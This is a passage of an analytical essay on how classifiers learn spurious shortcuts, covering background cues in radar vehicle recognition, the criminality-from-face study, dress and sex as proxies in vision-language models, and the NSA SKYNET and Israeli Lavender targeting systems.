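In a popular story with no confirmed source, an army's neural network learned to recognise the weather in its training photographs instead of the tanks. Better evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along an aircraft's path into a detailed image of the ground. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested recognition programs on MSTAR, a public American set of such images showing ten types of military vehicle.

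Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, trained a convolutional network on MSTAR. Its accuracy was 0.93 on held-out test images but only 0.41 on a second set, in which the vehicles were off-centre and rotated. Milligan attributes the drop to regularities in MSTAR, where every image has the same dimensions and shows a single, centred vehicle on nearly uniform ground. A network could therefore rely on a vehicle's outline at one fixed position, or on slight differences in the ground, and neither would carry over to the second set.

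The two figures are not fully comparable, because the results for MSTAR list seven classes and those for the second set list ten. Four of the ten (the T72, BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70) are not among the original seven, so a network limited to those seven answers could never identify them correctly. The new classes cannot fully explain the drop, since the average share of vehicles identified correctly still fell from 0.92 to 0.39 for the six classes in both tables. But ten possible answers leave more room for confusion than seven.

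The source of the second set is also unclear. Milligan calls it ATRNet-STAR, but *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of that name with 40 vehicle types, all civilian. One of its test settings adds the ten MSTAR classes, according to *SAR-GTR* (2025). Milligan may have used that setting.

Rotation also changes the vehicle's own appearance, because metal surfaces reflect radar differently in different directions, so a network could fail on a rotated tank even if it had learned only about tanks. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured a related effect by changing the radar's downward angle. Accuracy was 83–89% at an angle included in training, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Much of the fall that Milligan observed could therefore come from unfamiliar views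 of the vehicle rather than from shortcuts.

### Classifying the ground without the vehicle

A more direct test is to remove the vehicle and check whether a network can still identify it. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods were scoring well on MSTAR by using ground that looked the same in training and test images. Shaya repeated the test with a modern network, ConvNeXt, on MSTAR and the newer ATRNet-STAR. Liu and colleagues had collected ATRNet-STAR in five scenes and placed the vehicles off-centre, partly to avoid MSTAR's weaknesses.

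Shaya made two versions of each image, one with a square containing the vehicle blacked out and one with everything outside such a square blacked out, and trained a separate network on each version. The last column of the table gives results for networks trained on two simple scenes and tested on three that were more cluttered.

| What the network saw | MSTAR, 10 classes | ATRNet-STAR, 40 classes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
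|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Surroundings only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% on MSTAR comes from a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide. On ATRNet-STAR, the position of the blacked-out square could have revealed which vehicle it covered, but a network given only this position scored 5.2%. More varied scenes had therefore not removed the shortcut. One likely reason is that the standard ATRNet-STAR test uses a random split, which can put near-identical views of the same vehicle on the same patch of ground in both the training and test sets.

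A network that trained only on the ground shows that the ground contains enough information to identify many vehicles. It does not show how much an ordinary network uses that information when the vehicle is visible. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, examined this for eight networks trained on whole MSTAR images. They divided each image into the vehicle ($T$), its radar shadow ($S$) and the surrounding ground ($G$), and replaced different combinations of regions with noise. If $v$ is the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible, the contribution of the ground is

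$$\phi_G = \tfrac13\,[v(G)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac16\,[v(TG)-v(T)] + \tfrac16\,[v(SG)-v(S)] + \tfrac13\,[v(TSG)-v(TS)].$$

This quantity, called a Shapley value, is the average change in the score from revealing the ground, over all possible orders of revealing the three regions. The ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total contribution, depending on the network. The network with the largest share, a small version of ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%. Accuracy on MSTAR therefore did not indicate how much a network depended on the ground.

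The vehicles all stood on flat grassland, but the ground still differed by vehicle type. Li and colleagues found that each type had a characteristic ratio between its own brightness and that of the ground around it, and that these ratios were similar in the training and test images. When they randomised the ratios, the networks relied less on the ground, although the larger networks still used its texture.

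In Shaya's test, relying on the surroundings reduced accuracy in new scenes. A network given only the surroundings scored 75.6% on held-out images from the scenes it had trained on, but 6.9% in new scenes. Hiding the surroundings raised accuracy in new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%.

Even with the surroundings outside the visible square removed, accuracy was far below the 94.7% that the network achieved in familiar scenes, so those surroundings explain only part of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may come from the ground that was still visible. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical box around a vehicle only 45, so about two thirds of the square was outside the box. Unfamiliar views and other differences between the scenes may account for the rest.

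Shaya also found a case where the viewing angle became a proxy. Networks were trained on all 40 vehicles at one angle, but on only 30 of them at a second angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks correctly identified the other ten vehicles at the second angle only 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% for a network trained on no vehicles at that angle. In 89.5% of cases, they answered with one of the 30 vehicles they had seen from that angle. Shaya suggests the networks learned to associate the look of the second angle with those 30 vehicles. A military user would see good results for most vehicles at that angle, and confident mistakes for the rest.

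### Whether larger models escape the problem

A model trained on far more varied data might rely less on any one setting, and some results support this. Among the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were better at using backgrounds but also did better when the background was wrong. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) combined large general-purpose models, including DINOv2 and ChatGPT, to classify animals in camera-trap pictures without training on labelled ones. These combinations did about as well as the best conventionally trained classifier, at both familiar and new places.

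The results for radar are less favourable. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points above ConvNeXt. The two models scored almost equally on whole images, so this difference would not have appeared in an ordinary test. Shaya suggests that general training on radar images may teach a model a great deal about terrain, but did not test this.

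Background also affects many kinds of image model. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into scenes that ranged from closely related to unrelated. They tested 35 models, including CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text. On average, accuracy fell steadily as the scene became less related to the object, by 9 to 19 points in all, but it rose in a minority of scenes, often human environments.

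Some of these errors occurred even though the model had detected the object. Bersch and colleagues found pictures for which many patches inside a vision transformer pointed to the right object, but the model's final answer was wrong. The correct class was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes promoted the second choice raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although the researchers chose and tested the rule on the same pictures.

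Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have the broadest training of all. Ordinary tests may overstate their ability, because most show objects in their usual settings, as *ORIC* (2025) points out. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on 124 misleading patterns from realistic questions about images, and found that even the leading models often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns that were new to the models, but reduced the models' overall performance.

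Another test is to remove an object from a picture and ask the model whether the object is there. If the model answers yes, the rest of the scene must have prompted the answer. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* used such pictures to retrain three open models from the LLaVA and Qwen families. The retraining reduced these errors and, in most tests, did not lower general performance.

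*MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 vision-language models on 624 pairs of similar images. Both images in a pair came with the same question, but one contained a misleading cue. The commercial models generally held up better than the open ones, but every model lost more than 20% of its accuracy on the misleading images. The best open model lost 32% and the worst 49%. GPT-5-Chat's accuracy fell from 90% to 61% on visual illusions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 87% to 55% on mirror reflections.

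These results show that broad training does not prevent visual errors, but they are weaker evidence about backgrounds in particular, because the misleading cues were lookalikes, reflections, hidden parts and illusions, not objects in unusual places. Chen and colleagues also discarded many pairs that two small models answered correctly, so the remaining images were harder than a random selection. The commercial models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

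## Criminal record read from faces, and roles read from dress, age and sex

A criminal conviction is a legal status and, unlike an animal's species, is not visible in a photograph. Wu and Zhang (2016) trained classifiers to distinguish convicted men from others by their faces alone and reported almost 90% accuracy. They later reissued the paper with a reply to critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*.

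### The photographs and the result

Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or scars. They used a program to gather 1,126 of these from the web, showing men with many different jobs, about half of whom had university degrees. The other 730 photographs made up the "criminal" group. Police had published 330 as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest in confidence. The paper describes the whole group as convicted, although a wanted suspect may never have stood trial.

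The researchers cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, removed the colour, evened out the brightness and cleaned up traces of compression. They trained four kinds of classifier. Three used extracted measurements, such as the positions of the eye and mouth corners, and the fourth, a convolutional network, used the pixels directly. They divided the photographs into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine, repeating the whole process ten times with different divisions. The convolutional network was the most accurate, at 89.51%, compared with 61% for answering "not a criminal" every time.

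Wu and Zhang also looked for the facial features that separated the groups. On average, the men labelled criminal had a more curved upper lip, inner eye corners slightly closer together, and a smaller angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

### Smiles, collars and the choice of photograph

Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, offers a simpler explanation for two of these three features, which is that smiling spreads the corners of the mouth and straightens the upper lip. The web pictures probably came from company sites and professional profiles, where people choose pictures that make a good impression. The police pictures were not chosen for that purpose. In the paper's six sample photographs, the three non-criminals smile faintly and the three criminals frown or scowl. That is a small sample, but the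 critics saw the same difference in the average faces that Wu and Zhang had computed for each group.

A person's choice of photograph can reveal something about them even when their face does not. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed social class correctly about 57% of the time from pictures on dating websites, but only 51.5% of the time from pictures taken under standard conditions.

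In their reply, Wu and Zhang wrote that they had controlled for obvious smiles and sadness but not for fainter expressions. Their Chinese students and colleagues thought the non-criminal faces looked more relaxed but did not see them as smiling. A relaxed face can also depend on the occasion, so this reading does not support the claim about facial structure.

The researchers had a stronger answer to critics who noticed that only some of the men wore white-collared shirts. They had cropped out the collars before training. They conceded that they had no data on the men's social class, and guessed that controlling for it would lower accuracy. They also called it "a serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal. Calling Bullshit had raised the possibility that certain faces make a conviction more likely. In that case, a classifier could predict convictions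 correctly and still reveal nothing about who commits crimes.

### Why accuracy on held-out pictures could not settle the matter

Let $Y$ be 1 if a photograph has the label "criminal" and 0 if not, and let $S$ be 1 if it came from the police and 0 if it came from the web. In this collection $S = Y$ for every photograph, so for any classifier $f$ and any test set drawn from the collection,

$$P\big(f(X)=Y\big)=P\big(f(X)=S\big).$$

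The network's 89.51% accuracy is therefore also its accuracy at recognising police photographs. Dividing the collection in new ways or adding more pictures from the same two kinds of source cannot separate the two explanations.

Wu and Zhang ran further checks, but these addressed other problems. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%. They reasonably concluded that the network had not merely memorised its training pictures. They also concluded that the two groups must differ intrinsically, but this does not follow. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with the source of the photographs as well as with conviction, so accuracy should fall whether the network had learned differences between the groups or between the sources.

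They also added random noise to hide any traces left by particular cameras. With clearly visible noise, the network's accuracy fell to about 77%. Classifiers that used only the positions of facial landmarks lost less accuracy, scoring 77–79%. This is fair evidence that camera traces did not produce the whole result. But a smile remains visible through noise and moves the landmarks, so the classifiers could still have relied on it.

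Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily a difference in source can produce such a score. They took 1,721 police mugshots from one public collection and 1,721 ordinary face photographs from another, and labelled the first set "criminal" and the second "non-criminal". A simple classifier based on the directions of edges scored 95.86% on held-out pictures. When they gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected few or no convicted people, it labelled 63% of them criminal.

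Bowyer and colleagues mainly criticised a later paper by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy. Every "criminal" picture in that paper was a printed mugshot digitised with the same model of camera, while the other pictures were photographs of live people taken with various cameras. Wu and Zhang had taken more care to remove technical differences, and Bowyer and colleagues did not test Wu and Zhang's photographs, so the demonstration shows only what could have produced their result. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph.

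They also argue that no consistent set of labels is possible. A man could be photographed before he thinks of a crime, after he decides on it, after he commits it, after his conviction and after his release. A developer would have to decide which of the five portraits to label "criminal", yet none of these events changes his face in a distinctive way. A change in the law can also change the correct label for an old photograph. Protected status, which can also change within minutes, raises the same difficulty.

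Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of their method and calculated how badly it would perform. They assumed that 0.36% of men were criminals, that the network would flag 89% of them, and that its false alarm rate would be 7%. Among 100,000 men, it would then correctly flag about 320 and wrongly flag about 6,970, so only 4.4% of those flagged would be criminals. This estimate also assumes the error rates would stay the same for photographs from other sources, which the 63% result gives reason to doubt.

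### Occupations read from headscarves and hair

A user can ask a vision-language model in words what role a person has, so the model needs no special training set of criminals or soldiers. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tested five small open models on 420 cropped photographs of faces, 30 for each combination of seven racial categories and two sexes. The models had to choose from 32 labels, ranging from engineer and farmer to "Criminal". They gave a label alone under one prompt, a label with reasons under another, and their three best labels with reasons under a third.

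Several models cited religious or cultural dress. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B labelled a man in a turban "Criminal" and explained that turbans were associated with "certain criminal subcultures or gangs". Other models took a turban as a sign of a farmer or a homemaker. Gemma-3-4B gave a woman's hijab as a reason to suggest social worker, teacher or homemaker, and LLaVA-1.5-7B associated dreadlocks with musicians. The models rarely answered "Criminal". The highest total for that answer across the five models was 8 when they gave only a label and 5 when they also gave reasons.

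The photographs had no record of the people's real occupations, so the study measured patterns in the answers, not their accuracy. The prompts also required the models to choose a label "despite the limited context", and the list had no "cannot tell" option, so some of the bad answers result from how the question was posed. A targeting system with only the labels "fighter" and "civilian" would also force a model to choose, even though the law has a rule for cases of doubt.

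The stated reasons also do not show what caused an answer. In Qwen-2.5-VL-3B's output, a smile was the stated reason for labelling a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker. If the smile had decided the answer, both should have received the same label. Desai and colleagues suggest that such reasons may be rationalisations added afterwards, and that the models may respond to features absent from the stated reasons. An officer who reads "carrying a weapon" beside a machine's recommendation could not assume that the weapon had led to it.

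### Changing one detail at a time

Editing pictures gives better evidence of what causes a model's judgments. For *StylisticBias* (2026), Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues generated 500 artificial faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one attribute at a time, such as glasses, a tattoo or clothing. Six open models then chose one description from each of 25 pairs, including "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" and "wealthy" or "poor". Developers could test a targeting classifier in a similar way.

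Clothing style shifted the answers most, and worn or distressed clothes had a stronger effect than smart ones. About 15 attributes accounted for nearly 80% of the total change. The effects were largest for judgements about wealth and style, where clothes are at least relevant, and smaller for judgements of personality. However, the clothing pictures showed the whole body, while the original portraits showed only head and shoulders, so some of the measured effect of clothing may come from the change in framing.

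A test using text suggests that appearance is likely to matter most when there are no signs of a threat. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) asked eleven language models to classify emergency calls for a police response, using transcripts that were identical except for a single detail about a suspect. On the study's scale, religious appearance changed the classification by 0.193 on average, compared with 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. The changes averaged 0.207 in scenarios without signs of a threat and 0.015 in the others.

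If image models behave similarly, a person's dress would influence them least when the picture shows an attack and most when it shows someone standing in a street. Surveillance produces far more pictures of people standing in streets than of attacks, and the law presumes that those people are civilians.

### The missing test of "civilian", "soldier" and "militant"

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the US military used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and that it has adopted them much faster than anyone can test them for such work. No one appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 in which models classified people in pictures as civilians, soldiers or militants and were scored against the people's actual status.

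*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) uses only the categories "person" and "vehicle", so it does not separate civilians from soldiers or civilian cars from tanks. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) includes "soldier" as one of seven military categories in a set of drone images. A high score on that set would show only that the detector's output matched the labels people had given the images.

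*Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) comes closer to military use. The researchers had small vision-language models check the objects that a detector found in 55 synthetic videos. But the makers of a synthetic video decide what each figure in it is, so even a perfect score would not show how well a model can infer the status of real people.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tests legal judgement directly, but with 136 written scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of armed conflict in 92% of them, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B in 31%. A written scenario can state facts that a camera would not have recorded, as with the ammunition driver discussed earlier.

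*HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a remote-controlled robot that labelled an unarmed person a civilian and an armed one a "probable terrorist", defined as "a human with a gun". Because this definition relies only on what a camera can see, the network could score perfectly by detecting guns and still mislabel every armed police officer.

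### Military-age males

Armed forces used age and sex as signs of fighter status long before they had classifiers. The phrase "military-age male" describes a man or older boy who looks old enough to fight, whatever he is doing. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all military-age males killed in a drone strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The rule applied to counting the dead, not to choosing targets, but it reversed the presumption of civilian status.

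A rule that flags men as fighters would flag mostly civilians, even though most fighters are men. In the earlier hypothetical district of 10,000 people and 200 fighters, suppose that 2,500 residents are men of military age, including 190 of the fighters. Flagging all 2,500 would find 95% of the fighters, but 92% of the people flagged would be civilians.

If an army used a counting rule of this kind to label the men killed in past strikes as fighters, and then trained a classifier on those records, the classifier would learn to label men near a target as fighters. Some checks by human operators rely on the same proxy. Operators reportedly confirmed only that a target chosen by the Israeli system Lavender was male.

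Lawyers disagree about how far the law limits such criteria. Some experts cited by SIPRI consider very general target profiles hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person in context. Others hold that the law gives armed forces wide discretion in designing profiles, which makes it harder to say when the use of age or sex is arbitrary. SIPRI itself holds that an unreasonable criterion that leads to foreseeable, systematic errors falls outside that discretion and may be unlawful. The district's 92% would be a foreseeable error of this kind if age and sex were the only criteria. The argument is harder to apply to a system that combines age and sex with twenty other features, because people may not know how much weight age and sex carry.

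### Civilians mistaken for threats, and civilians not seen

According to SIPRI's 2025 report, bias could harm civilians by causing a system to mistake them for lawful targets or fail to detect them. The first error threatens the principle of distinction. The second affects proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, because a commander cannot weigh harm to people the system has missed.

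The report also gives examples of the first error that don't involve men with guns. A system trained on little data about people with psychosocial, intellectual or sensory impairments might classify shouting, or a failure to respond, as hostile. If the news media publish more pictures of dark-skinned than of light-skinned terrorists, a system trained on those pictures might be more likely to treat black people as threats. An example of the second error is that a system trained without pictures of people in wheelchairs might not detect them.

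These are projections. SIPRI based the report on published literature, five interviews and a February 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical attacks. The main text describes no field incident in which investigators traced harm to a biased AI system. This does not rule out such harm, since armed forces rarely publish the data needed to trace it.

Some of the conditions behind the projections are better documented. SIPRI reports that people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime but up to 30% during a conflict, so training data gathered before a war could underrepresent them. Similarly, an army that estimated the number of civilians near a target from phone activity would miss those without phones, and might approve an attack it would have called off after an accurate count.

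## SKYNET: phone movements as a sign of being a courier

Phone records show where a phone has been and how its owner uses it. In 2012, under a program called SKYNET, researchers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested whether such records could identify the couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one of these couriers, partly through calling patterns. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the researchers' slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them.

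### Eighty features and seven phone identities

The NSA's *SKYNET* slides (2012) describe a search through about 55 million phones that were seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The researchers looked for "different people using phones in similar ways" rather than following chains of calls outward from known couriers.

They reduced each phone's records to 80 features covering travel, daily routine and social contacts. One was the number of different cell towers a phone had used, which was higher for the couriers' phones than for typical phones. The companion slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) list other signs that interested analysts, such as phones that only received calls, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips and visits to airports. Analysts also asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and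 whom they called on arrival.

The researchers had seven examples of couriers' phone identities, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity. A courier who swaps SIM cards can have several pairs, so the seven may have belonged to fewer than seven people. The researchers held out one pair, trained the classifier on the other six, checked how highly it scored the held-out pair, and repeated this for all seven. They also drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier, a common approach when nobody has labelled the general population. This assumption probably did little harm, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about two of them.

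The first method averaged the couriers' features and scored each phone by its closeness to that average. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the method also flagged 20% of the ordinary phones. A version limited to features labelled "outgoing" flagged 43%, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

A *random forest* did much better. It consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone used more than 40 towers in a month. The training program builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples, and a phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's. The forest again missed half the couriers, but its false alarm rate was 0.18%. The rate fell to 0.008% after the researchers added more training examples.

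Seven examples are too few to support such precise figures. A classifier that found four of the seven might find anywhere from about 18% to 90% of new couriers. The researchers also averaged the reciprocals of the held-out phones' ranks and reported about 1/10. That average doesn't mean a typical courier appeared in the top ten, because one phone in second place and another in fifth would produce almost the same figure even if the other five ranked in the thousands.

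In Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argued that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the evaluation would be worthless if the researchers had trained and tested it on the same records. The researchers held out the couriers, but the slides do not show whether they also held out the ordinary phones. A random forest can almost memorise its training examples, so reusing those phones would have made the false alarm rate look too low.

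### How many flagged phones would belong to couriers

Even a very low false alarm rate produces many errors in a population of 55 million. At 0.18%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones, a figure that Popular Science also gives. At 0.008%, it would wrongly flag about 4,400.

The share of flagged phones that belong to couriers also depends on how many couriers there are:

$$P(C\mid F)=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f},$$

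where $C$ means that a phone belongs to a courier, $F$ that the classifier flags it, $\pi$ is the share of all phones that belong to couriers, $r$ is the share of couriers' phones that the classifier finds, and $f$ is the false alarm rate. The slides give no total for couriers, so the table assumes 1,000, each with one phone.

| Training examples | False alarm rate | Ordinary phones flagged | Couriers found | Couriers among those flagged |
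|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Known couriers and added phones | 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | 10% |

With only 100 couriers, the better classifier's 10% would fall to about 1%. For half the flagged phones to belong to couriers, there would have to be 8,800 couriers. The 0.008% is uncertain because it corresponds to only eight phones in a sample of 100,000. From sampling error alone, the number of false alarms nationwide could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

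These calculations do not show that the NSA treated thousands of people as couriers. Analysts could look at only the highest scores, and the researchers examined the top 500. If one in ten phones on a list belonged to a courier, couriers would be more than 5,000 times as common on the list as in the whole population. Such a list could be very useful for deciding whom to investigate, but nine in ten people on it would not be couriers.

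A national average also does not show who is wrongly flagged. If 55,000 of the phones belonged to traders, drivers, reporters and others who travel much as couriers do, and all 4,400 false alarms fell on them, their false alarm rate would be 8%, a thousand times the average. A random sample of phones would include few of theirs, so a better test would have compared couriers with other frequent travellers. The researchers had already seen how much the comparison group mattered when their averaging method, which had seemed promising in earlier experiments, did much worse against phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

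### Labels filtered by the features being learned

To get more training examples, the researchers searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone numbers in the matching reports. They kept only mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Travel was also one of the features the classifier learned from.

Suppose the reports contain 100 mobile numbers, of which 40 belong to couriers and 60 to relatives, taxi drivers and other contacts. Thirty of the couriers and 15 of the others have "interesting" travel patterns. The filter keeps these 45 phones, and the researchers label them all as couriers' phones. A classifier that detected only interesting travel would find every labelled phone, although a third of the labels would be wrong. It would miss the ten couriers without such patterns, but the test would not count those misses because the filter had already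 removed their phones.

The slides don't make clear whether the 0.008% came from a test on the original seven identities alone or also on the added phones. If the test included the added phones, the filter could explain part of the improvement. If it used only the original seven, the extra examples did help the classifier find them, but the result would still be weak evidence about couriers with different habits. Another measure, the average reciprocal rank, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

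The researchers also thought they were "on the right track" because the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, whereas a random selection would have contained fewer than one. This is some evidence that the scores picked out people who interested the agency, but not that those people were couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included alleged al-Qaeda and Taliban members, officers of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The check also may not have been independent, because phones named in reports about couriers are more likely than most to be under surveillance. It is unclear from the slides whether the researchers excluded their added training examples from the 21.

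### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as probably belonging to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Other phones among the 55 million may have scored higher. The slide also labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera.

The classifier probably did not produce those labels. The slide includes Zaidan's number in a US database of suspected terrorists, so The Intercept inferred that the government already had a file on him. The slides offer no evidence that he belonged to either group, and the NSA declined to explain the basis for the labels.

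Zaidan's work may also explain his score. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received al-Qaeda's recorded messages for broadcast, including a cassette a man handed him in 2002 and another left at his office gate in 2004. Like a courier, a reporter who covers armed groups may travel between the cities where they operate, stay overnight, wait for calls and meet people who change phones often. Phone records show the journey but not whether the traveller carried a recording for broadcast or orders for an attack. The slides do not show which features raised Zaidan's score, so the exact cause is unknown.

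Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. In a written statement, he said that inferring a journalist's affiliation from contacts, call logs or sources was "an absurd distortion of the truth". In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he added that he had lived openly in Islamabad and published every interview, and that millions of people lived in Lahore and Faisalabad. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan "a first class journalist".

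In his letters, bin Laden also treated Zaidan as a journalist. In one from 2010, he discussed how to influence a documentary that Zaidan was planning, and in another he worried that someone might track Zaidan to a meeting without his knowledge. By August 2026, Zaidan had become media adviser to Syria's presidency (Eyon, 2026, *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch*).

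### Whether scores led to strikes

The slides do not show that a SKYNET score led to a drone strike. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what people say. The Intercept reports that other leaked documents describe analysts using such records to help identify drone targets. Neither source shows how anyone used SKYNET's results. The companion slides include a "human in the loop" who evaluates travel reports and decides which matter most.

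According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, phone analysis was more likely one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. The article finds no legal reason to treat such analysis differently from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong. On this view, the legal question is how much weight people gave a score and what else they checked.

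Zaidan sued the US government, believing it had put him on a list of people to kill. In 2018, a federal judge dismissed his claim because he had shown no link between SKYNET and such a list. Bilal Abdul Kareem, a journalist who sued with him, had survived five bombings in Syria. An appeals court dismissed Kareem's case in January 2021 because he lacked standing to sue (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Neither ruling established how the United States chose its targets.

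### The legal dispute over signature strikes

In a *signature strike*, the attacker does not know the targets' names and selects them because their behaviour or other characteristics resemble those of terrorists. A *personality strike* targets a known individual. SKYNET scores phones and applies no force, but like a signature strike, it uses a pattern to infer what someone is.

*'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (Heller, 2013) states that signature strikes were the large majority of American drone attacks. *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Heller, Opinio Juris, 2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 militants killed between 2008 and 2010 were senior or mid-level figures whose identities the United States could have known beforehand.

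The Heritage Foundation's *Drone Strikes* recounts how Obama administration officials argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and also had a right to defend itself against imminent attacks. Heller replies that self-defence may justify using force in another country, but each strike must also comply with either the law of armed conflict or human rights law. *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, by Heyns, Akande and colleagues, similarly holds that a strike must satisfy every body of law that applies to it.

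Heller concludes that some signature strikes clearly comply with the principle of distinction, while others violate it or require evidence that the United States was unlikely to have before attacking. He also finds that human rights law would forbid most of the signature strikes that the law of armed conflict permits.

The result depends heavily on the signature. ProPublica collected officials' descriptions of signatures, which included handling explosives, running a training camp, travelling in armed groups towards the war in Afghanistan and "consorting with known militants". Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Unlike age and sex, explosives and weapons are evidence of what people are doing, although even bomb-making can fall outside Melzer's definition of direct participation. *Drones, My Lai, and Prosecuting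 the Powerful* (2012) quotes Heller calling the "military-age male" signature unlawful.

SKYNET's features are also weak evidence of participation in hostilities. A phone that changes SIM cards and visits Lahore might belong to a courier, but even correctly identifying a courier would not settle that person's legal status. By Melzer's criteria, someone carrying orders for a particular attack would probably be participating directly, while someone carrying a leader's letters to relatives would not. Just Security warns that relying on such data could replace a test based on conduct with one based on association.

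Civilians also need some way to know which acts could make them targets, so that they can protect themselves. They can avoid carrying ammunition for an armed group, but they cannot reasonably know that sharing a phone or travelling to a nearby city might count against them.

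## Lavender: contacts and phone habits as a sign of membership in an armed group

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that marks residents of Gaza as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two Palestinian armed groups. The officers said its ratings led to strikes, whereas the SKYNET slides don't link a phone's score to a strike. Evidence about Lavender comes from the officers' anonymous testimony, a Human Rights Watch reconstruction based on what Israeli officers had said and written in public, and the Israeli military's statements.

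### The officers' testimony

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister outlet, Local Call, reports the testimony of six officers who had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 and had worked first-hand with AI that generated targets. They said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. This figure is a count of people marked, not people attacked. According to a Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, it came from four of the six officers, who gave it as the length of the list at one stage early in the war.

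According to the officers, the army gave Lavender information about known operatives and had it look for the same characteristics in the general population. Abraham, quoted in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, says a person with several incriminating features gets a high rating and so "automatically becomes a potential target for assassination".

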